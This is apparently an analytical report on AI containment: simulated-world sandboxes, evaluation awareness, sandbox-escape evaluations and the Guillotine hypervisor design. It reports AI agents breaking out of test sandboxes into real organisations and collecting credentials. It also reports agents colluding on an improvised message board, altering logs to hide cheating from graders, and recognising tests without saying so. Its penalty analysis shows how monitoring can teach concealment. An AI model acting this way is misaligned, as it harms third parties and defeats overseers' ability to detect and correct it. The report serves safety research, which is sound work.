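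One way to contain a market of AI agents is to give them their own currency and regulate its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose agents hold 10 million credits and no more than 100,000 can be exchanged in a day. If the agent market collapses, at most 1% of the credits can leave each day, which gives regulators time to act. But a company with 2 million credits in savings would become poorer at once, without exchanging any. The limit also applies only to money, so an agent could still do harm outside the market by selling defective software or persuading a person to sign a bad contract.

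The currency could also make the market fairer. Every user would start with the same number of credits, and agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time. The aim is for nobody to prefer someone else's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Tomašev and colleagues admit that equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding. One person could also register a thousand agents to collect a thousand budgets, so they suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person.

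The proposed supervision has several tiers. AI overseers would watch transactions in real time, a second automated layer could freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts would decide only the most difficult cases. Automated monitoring can keep up with the market, and giving people fewer cases to review should reduce approval fatigue. However, an overseer built on the same model as the traders might miss the same things they do, and freezing many accounts by mistake could disrupt trade.

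Agents would also carry digitally signed records of their past behaviour, which other agents could check before dealing with them. These records help against ordinary fraud, where a cheat has to keep finding new victims, but are weaker against a system that behaves well until it can gain more from one betrayal than from its reputation.

Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a "controllable design variable", though they say no single actor controls it. A company can restrict its own agents but can't stop its competitors from connecting theirs to the human economy. Only governments, or companies acting together, could set the permeability of the whole system, and they would have to do it before too many businesses depended on the connections.

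There is still little evidence for the proposals. The paper mentions early proof-of-concept studies of auctions between agents and recommends supervised pilots, such as running a university's energy grid or a city's delivery vehicles. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) suggests first testing market rules in simulated economies, where researchers can introduce shocks and watch them spread among households, companies and banks. Pilots could show whether the auctions work and whether the overseers catch fraud. They would show much less about contagion, because a safe pilot has to be too small to damage the surrounding economy.

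## Keeping the system inside a simulated world

An AI system can plan to manipulate people only if it knows that people exist. Operators could therefore raise a system in a virtual world that contains no information about ours, and see how it behaves before they let it learn anything else. Jacob Cannell developed a version of this idea in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). "Simbox" is short for simulation sandbox, and LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", his plan for building systems that come to want what others want, or at least want others to have more control over their own future. Developers would use the simbox to test whether such a design works, and they could test other designs in it too.

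### What goes into the world

Cannell would start with a text game in which a language model describes the world and the agents type what they do. Later worlds might resemble Minecraft, and the most elaborate would look real. In all of them, agents have to cooperate, compete and master tools to survive.

He prefers fantasy settings, with magic in place of technology. An agent that works out the rules of magic becomes more powerful, so testers can see how inventive its design is without teaching it any real engineering. Spells can stand in for particular technologies, such as a weapon that could destroy the world.

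The designers leave computers, our history and even the words for computation and simulation out of the simulated world. Panels of people score how each agent treats the others, but the agents never see the scores, so they can't learn to please the judges. Usually only results leave the world, and for a risky agent the result may be just a score of a few bits.

Cannell considers religion a bigger design problem than escape. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so testers can't tell how it would behave without that reason. The designers have to write belief systems with no divine judgement, or with judgement based on something unrelated to kindness. Cannell's example is the Aztecs, who reserved one paradise for people who died by lightning, drowning or certain diseases. Such beliefs may be hard to sustain, since human societies have repeatedly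 invented gods who judge, though he takes some hope from Greek philosophy and Confucianism.

### How repeated runs test a design

Each run tests a design, meaning a way of building and training agents, more than any individual agent. Testers put agents of that design into a world with a mix of other agents and score their intelligence and altruism. They repeat this with different worlds and more capable agents, hoping to find a pattern that predicts how altruism changes as power grows. A single early score is weak evidence of a design's altruism, because Cannell expects his agents to begin by seeking power for themselves, which helps them learn, and to become altruistic only as they mature.

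Testers give the most promising designs a final test, in which one agent acquires enough magic to choose between two outcomes. It can give up its own life to resurrect and empower everyone else, or sacrifice everyone else to rule forever. Testers can also copy the other agents, living or dead, out of several finished worlds and ask which world they would choose to live in. More of them should choose a world where the agent with this power treated the others well.

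If a design passes, developers train a new system of that design in the real world. Cannell argues that the approach could require as little as this one extra training run, because developers need many exploratory runs anyway.

### Why the agents should stay inside

An agent in a simbox would lack the concepts needed to suspect it was in one, and its senses would fit the simulated physics. Cannell imagines that an agent from a cartoon world would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we would to accept one with four spatial dimensions.

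Cannell also argues that ability depends on knowledge. A genius who grew up in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but could not have built a computer. He accepts that a superintelligence might infer roughly what the outside world is like from a single lifetime of observations, but he thinks that it would need about as much computing power as a whole civilisation and that its operators would notice.

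This argument covers deliberate escape better than accidental escape. The simulated world is a program on a real computer, and an agent can exploit a bug in it without any concept of a computer. If an odd sequence of actions makes the program misbehave in a way that helps the agent, the agent can learn to repeat it. A simbox therefore still needs ordinary isolation around it. Cannell replies in part that security sandboxes have to hold malware designed to escape, whereas developers would design a simbox and its agents to fit together. This reply no longer holds if someone has tampered with the agents.

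### Realism, secrecy and cost

The more closely a simulated world resembles ours, the more a test there reveals about how an agent would behave here, but the more the agent can infer about us. The world's size also matters. In a world that can hold only a village, an agent may look unambitious because there is nothing to conquer. In one that seems as large as ours, it might try to build an enormous computer, and the simulation would have to fail or stop, which is a clue that the world is simulated. Designers could remove this clue by making minds separate from matter, so that nobody in the world can build a thinking machine, but then they couldn't observe what an agent would do with the chance to copy or improve itself.

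One sympathetic reviewer of the essay was fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if this was their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen once they balanced it against other goals. The reviewer's biggest concern was computing power. A small simulated village may be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but testers need a larger society to see how an agent treats outsiders.

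Cannell would reduce the computation needed for scenery by simulating only what agents can observe, as video games do. Most of the computation would then go to running the agents' minds. He estimated that a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at real-time speed or faster, provided that they shared most of their memory. If 100 copies of an agent lived in parallel worlds and pooled what they learned, each would learn nearly 100 times as fast, so 30 years of experience would take about four months at real-time speed. But agents with so much in common provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

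Even a flawless simulation's results may not transfer to reality. Cannell says the exact physics hardly matter, because intelligence can adapt to any physics. But he also argues that the training environment shapes a mind more than anything else does. If so, good behaviour from agents raised in a simulated world with magic is weak evidence that a system of the same design would behave well after learning from the internet. Testing a design in many very different worlds would help, since ours would then be one more variation. But only ours would contain everything the designers had left out of the simulations, including the fact that people test AI systems.

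Cannell also considers what simulators owe the minds they create. He wants them to avoid or fake pain where they can, and to archive every agent of moral worth so that someone can revive it later. Storing a 10-terabyte mind would have cost about $100 a year in 2022, and he expects that running one will eventually take about $10 of electricity a year. His general rule is to treat simulated minds as we would want to be treated if we were simulated, but he thinks the danger from unaligned AI currently outweighs this duty. The archive is a cheap and sensible precaution if such agents might have moral worth. But it doesn't settle whether people may create them for a test, deceive them about their whole world and deliberately put them in a harsh environment. Researchers might also learn less from painless worlds about how agents treat those who suffer.

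### Models that already know about tests

Today's language models don't meet Cannell's main condition, because the human text they learn from describes computers, simulations and tests of AI. He advised against putting such a system in a simbox. A moderately superhuman one might be hard to contain, and its awareness could spoil the test, which concerned him more. Even his simplest simbox could let in outside knowledge, because the language model that runs the game could mention something from our world to the agents.

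Testers of current models therefore have to build a convincing imitation of our world for a system that knows a lot about the real one. Plausibility to the model matters more than accuracy in such a test, because some of what the model believes is wrong. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about his work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn describes a scenario that told models in OpenAI's o4-mini series about their successor. The model insisted that the successor had to be GPT-5 and refused to believe in an o4 or o5, so Apollo had to rewrite the scenario to match.

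### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported how it changed over one experimental stretch of reinforcement learning. They gave early and late versions of the model scenarios in which it could lie, falsify records or deliberately underperform, and measured how often its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test. The share of samples that did rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) adds that this reinforcement learning was part of o3's training, took place before any safety training, and contained no alignment scenarios.

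On tests of ability, the same measure stayed at zero, so the model had not begun to call every test an alignment test. But it reasoned more about graders, rewards and oversight on both kinds of test, a broader habit that OpenAI calls metagaming. Incentives mattered in one scenario, where the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation became much more common over training. When the researchers reversed the rule so that a score below the threshold would block deployment, they found no such increase.

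This pattern doesn't seem to come from one company's mistake. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of an open model whose training differed only by about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Stated awareness of being evaluated roughly doubled with the extra training. Hobbhahn reports that it also rose in a small training run from which Apollo had removed every example that mentioned evaluation.

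The table also includes rates for later models, taken from the online forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* and from Forkast's report on Apollo's tests for OpenAI.

| Model | Samples with stated awareness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o3 training, early | 2% | OpenAI |
| o3 training, late | 20.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude models before Sonnet 4.5 | 1–3% | *Where we are on evaluation awareness* |
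| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10–15% | *Where we are on evaluation awareness* |
| GPT-5.5, a version from during training | 43% | Forkast |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | Forkast |

Rates from different sources aren't comparable because they depend heavily on the scenarios. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, Hobbhahn recalls a rate of 1 or 2% of cases, while another account of Apollo's work reports up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. The lower rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the model suspected tests less often or just that it mentioned its suspicions less often.

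Testers can ask a model directly whether an interaction looks like a test, instead of relying on what it volunteers. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether somebody was likely to use the output or only score it. The transcript's score was the fraction of answers that indicated a test.

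The main result is a number called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but that assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. Their measurements also depended on which model had written the real conversations. All the judges rated one Claude model's conversations the most realistic, so changing the mix of transcripts can change how the judges rank against one another.

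Researchers with access to a model's internals can use probes on its activations instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that such probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models' activations contain information about the difference, but not that the models use it.

### What a clean result is worth

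The value of a clean test result, one in which the model did nothing wrong, depends on whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. The evidence about this is mixed. When Apollo and OpenAI removed test-aware reasoning from a model's chain of thought, covert misbehaviour increased, and when they inserted it, covert misbehaviour decreased. Hobbhahn also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features for fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

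But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open models. One explanation is that removing the words doesn't remove the model's recognition of the test. Awareness may also matter more for hiding misconduct than for answering ordinary questions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that models refuse more often when they mention a test of either safety or ability, but this is only a correlation, and a suspicious prompt could cause both.

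Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls to 7.9%. If it recognises 80%, the rate falls to 2%, and if it recognises all of them, the rate falls to zero and gives no information about real use. Testers could correct for this if they knew how many tests the model recognised, but counting the tests it says it recognises gives only a lower limit. Collecting more clean results reduces statistical uncertainty but doesn't correct this error.

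In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples before the later stages of o3's training to 2.7% in the production version, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the test. OpenAI said it couldn't yet distinguish the two. In another scenario, metagaming and misconduct both increased, so awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better. A model may recognise the test and still guess wrongly what its graders want.

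Models that recognise a test without saying so are a practical problem too. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos acted as if it recognised tests, with no sign of this in its reasoning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That decision seems reasonable because a clean result might only have given false confidence, though a bad one would still have been useful evidence.

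Better tests can help somewhat. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended much more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. So developers should probably spend less effort adding realistic detail to a scenario and more on giving the model a task that somebody would really want done. They can also adjust a model's activations to suppress its suspicion. Hobbhahn worries that any such remedy might make awareness less visible without reducing its influence.

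### Mistaking real systems for simulated ones

A model can also make the opposite error and mistake a real situation for a simulated one. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when the requests seem to have no real consequences. In a simulation, this compliance makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but it does real damage if the situation is real.

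Cybersecurity tests make this error more likely. Testers ask a model to break into a computer, which a well-behaved model should refuse to do unless it believes the computer is part of the exercise. The testers therefore tell the model that it is, and the model may have no good way to check from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such tests. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes the company as saying that in most cases the models held "a false belief about whether the environment was real".

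A model that mistakes a live system for part of an exercise may damage a company that never agreed to take part. This is worse than the opposite error, in which the model may refuse to continue and the testers lose a result. Testers can therefore instruct the model to stop whenever it finds signs of a live system. But realistic exercises contain many such signs by design, so a cautious model would often stop when no live system was involved, and an untrusted one might ignore the instruction.

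Telling a model that nothing is real weakens two safeguards, because it reveals the test and removes a reason for caution. If an exercise requires telling the model this, operators need a hard boundary that makes real targets unreachable whatever the model believes. They can check the boundary before each run by trying to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox.

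## Making the system less inclined to cross

Sandboxes have openings that a system could misuse and flaws that nobody has found yet, so it helps if the system doesn't try to get out. Developers can tell it where the limits are, penalise it during training for crossing them, or give it a goal that nothing outside the sandbox would help it reach. These are all soft boundaries, because they work only if the system responds to them as intended.

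### Instructions

Developers usually put instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's request. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computers outside its task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Because the prompt and software changed together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the instructions.

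Anthropic tested instructions more directly in November 2026 with an evaluation called Siren, which gave Claude models routine maintenance tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside, such as a login credential. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) explains that the prompts might urge the model to hurry or search thoroughly, but never allowed it to leave the sandbox. Recent models reached or looked outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but in about 2% or less when the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, according to an Anthropic post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

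The rules helped much less with an older model, Claude Mythos 5, which still crossed in nearly a quarter of scenarios, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Anthropic doesn't present any of these rates as estimates for real use. The recent models mentioned in 43–67% of scenarios that they might be in a test, and Anthropic can't tell whether they were careful because of their training or because they suspected a test. Even an agent that crossed in only 2% of tempting situations would have about an 87% chance of crossing at least once in 100 of them, assuming each situation is independent.

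Instructions can also be wrong. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access before cybersecurity tests in which Claude broke into three real organisations. Claude did have access, because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, as ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reports. Nothing enforced the limit described in the prompt.

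### Putting a price on crossing

Developers can also discourage crossing during training. Suppose they want a system to earn as much reward as possible while crossing the boundary only rarely. This is a constrained decision problem:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. R(π) is its expected reward, C(π) is the expected number of crossings, and d is the number developers are willing to accept.

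A standard approach is to subtract a penalty λ for every crossing and train the system to maximise R(π) − λC(π). A crossing then raises this total only if it adds more than λ to the reward. Developers raise λ if the system crosses too often, and can lower it if crossings are well below the limit.

For example, suppose that in every 1,000 tasks, crossing would gain 0.5 in 80 tasks, 2 in 15, 10 in 5, and nothing in the other 900.

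| Price λ | Crossings per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 11 | 0 |

If developers accept five crossings per 1,000 tasks, a penalty of 3 is enough. But the remaining five are those that benefit the system most, and they may also be the most harmful. With a single penalty, reading a harmless file counts as much as stealing a password, so developers need to set higher penalties for more dangerous crossings.

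They also can't penalise crossings that they don't detect. If a crossing gains g, and developers detect it with probability p and then subtract a penalty P, its average value is g − pP. It stops paying when

P > g/p

If the system gains 1 by crossing and developers detect it with probability p = 0.2, the penalty P must exceed 5 to deter crossing. If p is only 0.02, P must exceed 50. (If detection also cancels the gain, the thresholds are 4 and 49.) In the original problem, λ is the expected penalty, pP.

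Developers can't make up for a weak monitor with a very large penalty alone, because the monitor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and the penalty for each flag is 50, the average penalty for a harmless action is 0.5. The system may then learn to avoid useful actions that merely resemble crossings.

### How penalties can teach concealment

A system can avoid a penalty by not crossing or by not getting caught. Suppose it has two ways to cross, each gaining 1, and the penalty for getting caught is 10. Developers detect the obvious way half the time and the hidden way 2% of the time. The obvious way is worth 1 − 5 = −4 on average, and the hidden way is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Training will therefore discourage the obvious way and encourage the hidden one.

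If the system crossed 100 times in each way before training and 200 times in the hidden way afterwards, detections would fall from 52 to 4. The total number of crossings would still be 200, but developers who looked only at detections would think they had removed 92% of the problem. A penalty of 60 would make the hidden way unprofitable too, but it would also increase the reward for finding a way that is even harder to detect.

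This argument is about incentives, but training may instead teach a system a general reluctance to cross. Anthropic thinks training against crossing boundaries partly explains why, in Siren, its newer models less often misused what they found outside, though Infobae reports that the company couldn't fully explain the improvement.

OpenAI found in its investigation that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders wouldn't notice they had cheated. The attempts it observed did not change the logs that its graders and monitors use, and it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. These findings give some reason to worry about concealment, but they don't show that penalties taught the models to hide.

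The threat of detection can even lead to more crossing. In July, most of OpenAI's agents had already got the answer to their task by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. According to OpenAI, this belief led many of them to keep attacking Hugging Face. The grader did not check how they had found the answer, so continuing could not have improved their scores.

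Developers can reduce the problem by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to measure behaviour. Training doesn't reward the system for evading that particular monitor, so the monitor gives a more independent estimate of how often the system still crosses. Developers can also plant bait, as Anthropic did in Siren, and log every use of it. But a system that recognises the bait may learn to avoid only the bait.

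### Training that rewards crossing

A system gains from crossing a boundary mainly because of how its developers reward it. When OpenAI reviewed the training behind the model that drove most of the July incident, it found that some tasks had rewarded shortcuts. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test setup to copy the original and was rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour. Another agent had to do something that its interface didn't allow, so it took control of the machine, and training rewarded cases like this too. Over one training run that contributed to the model, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often.

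Developers can't penalise every shortcut, because they often want clever ones. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

Tasks that the agents couldn't solve also contributed. The incident took place during ExploitGym, an evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board. Harder tasks presumably also took longer, so it isn't clear how much difficulty and reasoning time each contributed.

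Some training tasks had been impossible by accident. In May, for example, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to get access through a service meant only for software packages.

An agent that stops honestly on such a task normally earns nothing, so crossing only has to be worth more than zero. Developers can change this by paying a reward s for correctly reporting that a task can't be done. Crossing then stops paying when

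P > (g − s)/p

With g = 1, p = 0.02 and s = 0.5, the required penalty falls from 50 to 25. But the graders must check each report that a task is impossible. If they accept every such report, a system with a 40% chance of earning 1 by solving the task would do better to give up and take the 0.5.

In training, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions even after they find exposed credentials or meet other, persuasive agents. Staff will intervene in training runs when misbehaviour reaches set thresholds of severity. In Siren, Claude models also crossed the boundary less often when they had a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, which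 offers some support for giving agents a safe way to stop.

### Removing the action instead

If a system can't take an action, developers don't need to estimate what the system would gain from it, detect its use or hope that the system responds to a penalty. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its documentation for managed agents, does not count a model's behaviour as a security control. A blocked model may try another way, so Anthropic advises customers to limit network access to the destinations they need.

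Removing an action also removes its legitimate uses, and developers can only remove actions they know about. OpenAI had not given the agents in July direct internet access, but they found another way to get online. A system that had really learned not to cross the boundary would also avoid routes its developers had missed. Removal makes the most sense for actions that a task doesn't need or that could do great damage. Penalties suit actions that are often legitimate but sometimes not, such as deleting files.

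### An agent with no use for the outside

An agent that wants as much reward as possible over its whole future has a reason to seek power, because power could let it control its own reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a theoretical agent without this incentive. They call it BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence". It is myopic in that it cares only about reward in the current episode, which works as follows:

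1. A human operator enters a sealed room containing the computer, and the door locks. No information can leave while the door is closed.
2. At each step, the agent prints a limited amount of text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps or when a time limit runs out. If the operator presses the button to open the door earlier, the agent gets 0 for every remaining step, and the episode ends before the door opens.
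4. The operator leaves. Only now can anything the agent wrote affect the outside world.
5. An operator returns to start the next episode, and the door locks again.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.8 for each. If it works until the end, it gets 8. If it persuades the operator to open the door after four steps, it gets 3.2, even if the operator then gives it control of every computer in the world. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, BoMAI is rewarded for answers that somebody reads.

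BoMAI has to learn that the outside is useless to it. It considers a huge set of world-models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards, and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses all the actions instead. These episodes are more likely when the agent expects to learn more from them, and their probability falls toward zero over time.

An agent can make accurate predictions and still have a reason to influence the world outside the sandbox. One world-model may define the reward as the number the operator types, while another defines it as the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody might alter after the door opens. Both fit the evidence if nobody has ever altered the memory. But an agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the stored number.

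Cohen and colleagues make such models less probable by penalising the working memory that models use. A world-model has ℓ cells of working memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Other things being equal, its starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs three more cells starts out a thousand times less probable. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and updating it afterwards. An agent that plans with this model sees no benefit in changing the outside world.

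The paper calls a world-model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the agent caused during the same episode. The main safety theorem concerns the probability that, from some episode onwards, the agent's most probable world-model is always benign:

lim (β → 0) P(the most probable world-model is benign in every episode after some episode i₀) = 1

Designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough. Another theorem shows that, over time, the agent earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, or falls short by an amount that approaches zero.

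The proof of safety first shows that the most probable model eventually predicts the results of the agent's own behaviour almost perfectly. If β is small enough, this model very probably ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The paper then assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that, so the most probable model must be benign.

### Whether the result would carry over to real systems

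The theorem relies on two formal assumptions, a sealed room and an unaltered computer.

| Assumption | What it means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prior support | The agent's set of world-models includes a true one, and its set of possible mentors includes the real mentor | The sets must be so large that no computer could run the agent |
| Space requirements | Accurate models that aren't benign need more memory than the true one | The evidence is weak |
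| Sealed room | No information leaves while the door is closed | A covert channel would break the argument |
| Unaltered computer | The computer runs the algorithm as designed | Somebody may have tampered with an untrusted system |

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the journal version of the work, tests the memory assumption on ten simulated environments, such as balancing a pole or walking. Successful programs for the larger environments generally used wider neural networks, and width is a rough measure of memory. The smallest good network was 8 units wide for an environment described by 3 numbers, but 400 and 1,600 units wide for two environments described by 24. These results are only loosely related to the assumption, which is about how models of the same room compare with and without the outside world. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to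 have settled the matter, and suggest comparing environments where one contains the other.

Operators also can't use the theorem to determine when the agent has become safe. It applies only after some episode i₀, which could come very late. Cohen and colleagues reply that an agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans outside. That seems plausible, especially if the mentor demonstrates it, but they admit the argument is informal. A smaller β may also slow learning, because it usually lowers the true model's starting probability too.

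Even a perfectly unambitious agent may give harmful advice. BoMAI gets its reward for satisfying the operator, so it has no reason to make an answer true beyond making it convincing. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, since people can discover a bad answer and improve their methods. They suggest asking the agent, in a later episode, for the best argument against its own proposal. The journal version also puts two agents in the room to debate a yes-or-no question, and both lose if the door opens early. These measures may help, but the agent would still have no reason to prevent harm, even though it would have no desire to cause it. A convincing design for an unsafe medicine could hurt people before anybody found the mistake.

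The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it receives a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This defence works if the operator recognises the threat, but it also means giving up the episode's useful results.

A sealed room also rules out most of what people now use agents for, such as searching the web or working on a company's live systems. Each task has to fit into the time an operator can spend locked inside.

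BoMAI maximises its episode's reward by definition. Developers can reward a neural network one episode at a time, but they can't be sure that it will care only about that reward, and this is the biggest gap between BoMAI and current systems. In July, some of the OpenAI agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the group. OpenAI believes that unauthorised communication between agents began as a side effect of training them to work together. A developer who wanted a myopic agent would have to avoid such training, and would still need a way to check that the agent didn't care what happened after the episode.

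## Graded levels of isolation and how a system moves between them

When operators can't tell what an AI system's goals are, they can start it in a strict sandbox, widen its access in steps as evidence accumulates, and narrow it again if something goes wrong. They need a graded set of access levels, rules for moving the system between them, and someone with the authority to decide when to move it.

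OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Models first train and run in sandboxes with no live internet access, then employees use them for practical work, and finally customers do. A model needs a safety review before each move. Employees can let a model reach the wider internet, the company's code and its internal chat, so at that stage OpenAI relies less on the sandbox and more on monitoring and the model's own good behaviour.

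*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a much more drastic set of isolation levels for models that might threaten humanity. The workshop paper presents only a design, with no prototype, measurements or security tests.

### Guillotine's hardware and its detector

An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the software it confines, which leaves side channels between them. To avoid these, the Guillotine hypervisor has model cores that run only the model's code and separate hypervisor cores that run only the supervising software. No wires connect the model cores to the hypervisor cores' memory.

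A hypervisor core, however, can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. It can also stop the model from adding new executable code. Mickens and colleagues intend this restriction to make it harder for a model to rewrite itself to become more intelligent.

The model has no direct access to the network, to storage or even to the graphics processors that do most of its calculations. It can use only ports, which are channels that the hypervisor grants for one device at a time. The model writes a request into a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. That core examines the request, carries it out if it seems reasonable, and puts the result in the shared area. The hypervisor can therefore log, change or refuse anything that enters or leaves. It also identifies itself to other computers as the host of a potentially dangerous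 model, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine machines so that models can't improve one another.

Mickens and colleagues assume a misbehaviour detector that receives observations from the hypervisor and judges whether the behaviour is suspicious. They treat it as a black box, though they suggest ways to build it, such as filtering prompts and answers or looking for dangerous patterns in the model's activations. The detector is part of the trusted computing base, so Guillotine works only if the detector does. Separate cores protect it from tampering but don't make it more accurate. Assuming a reliable detector is a strong assumption, since the monitors that companies use today miss a substantial share of harmful actions.

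### Six levels and seven administrators

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| 1. Standard | It uses the ports it has, under monitoring |
| 2. Probation | Administrators restrict its inputs or outputs, or log more of them |
| 3. Severed | It loses every port, but its cores stay on |
| 4. Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
| 5. Decapitation | The same, but the switches damage the cables, so people must replace them |
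| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding or electromagnetic pulses destroy the machines and the equipment around them |

The third level is the most useful for an investigation. The model can no longer affect anything outside, but hypervisor cores can still read its memory and feed it simulated inputs to see what it does. Taking the model offline is safer but erases its working memory.

Seven administrators supervise the system from a control console. At least five must agree to loosen the isolation, but three can tighten it. The supervising software can also tighten it without them but can never loosen it. The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular signals, and if either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

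The voting rule protects against a model that manipulates its supervisors. Such a model would have to win over five of the seven administrators, whether to get more access or to prevent the others from restricting it. If each administrator independently had a 10% chance of giving in, five or more would do so only about once in 5,700 attempts. But the administrators see the same evidence and talk to one another, so an argument that persuades one may well persuade the rest. If it always persuaded all of them or none, the chance of success would be 10%, the same as with a single administrator.

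Requiring only three votes makes sense when the restriction is easy to reverse. But three administrators could also order the destruction of a data centre. If each independently had a 10% chance of mistakenly voting for this, at least three would do so 2.6% of the time. Requiring more votes for the two destructive levels seems sensible.

Guillotine also needs laws, since a developer could otherwise run a dangerous model on ordinary hardware. Mickens and colleagues want regulators to specify how to build such hypervisors and to require them for models that pose systemic risk, a category in the EU's AI Act. Inspectors would read source code and check remotely that a model was running on genuine Guillotine hardware. They would also visit data centres to test the kill switches and look for equipment that a model had persuaded a technician to add. A company that followed the rules would face less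 liability if its model still caused harm.

Existing rules leave much more to the companies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* likewise describes conditions for halting development as commitments that developers make in their own policies.

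### Objections to the design

Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* raises several objections. Edera sells hypervisors, so it has a commercial interest, but most of its points don't depend on that.

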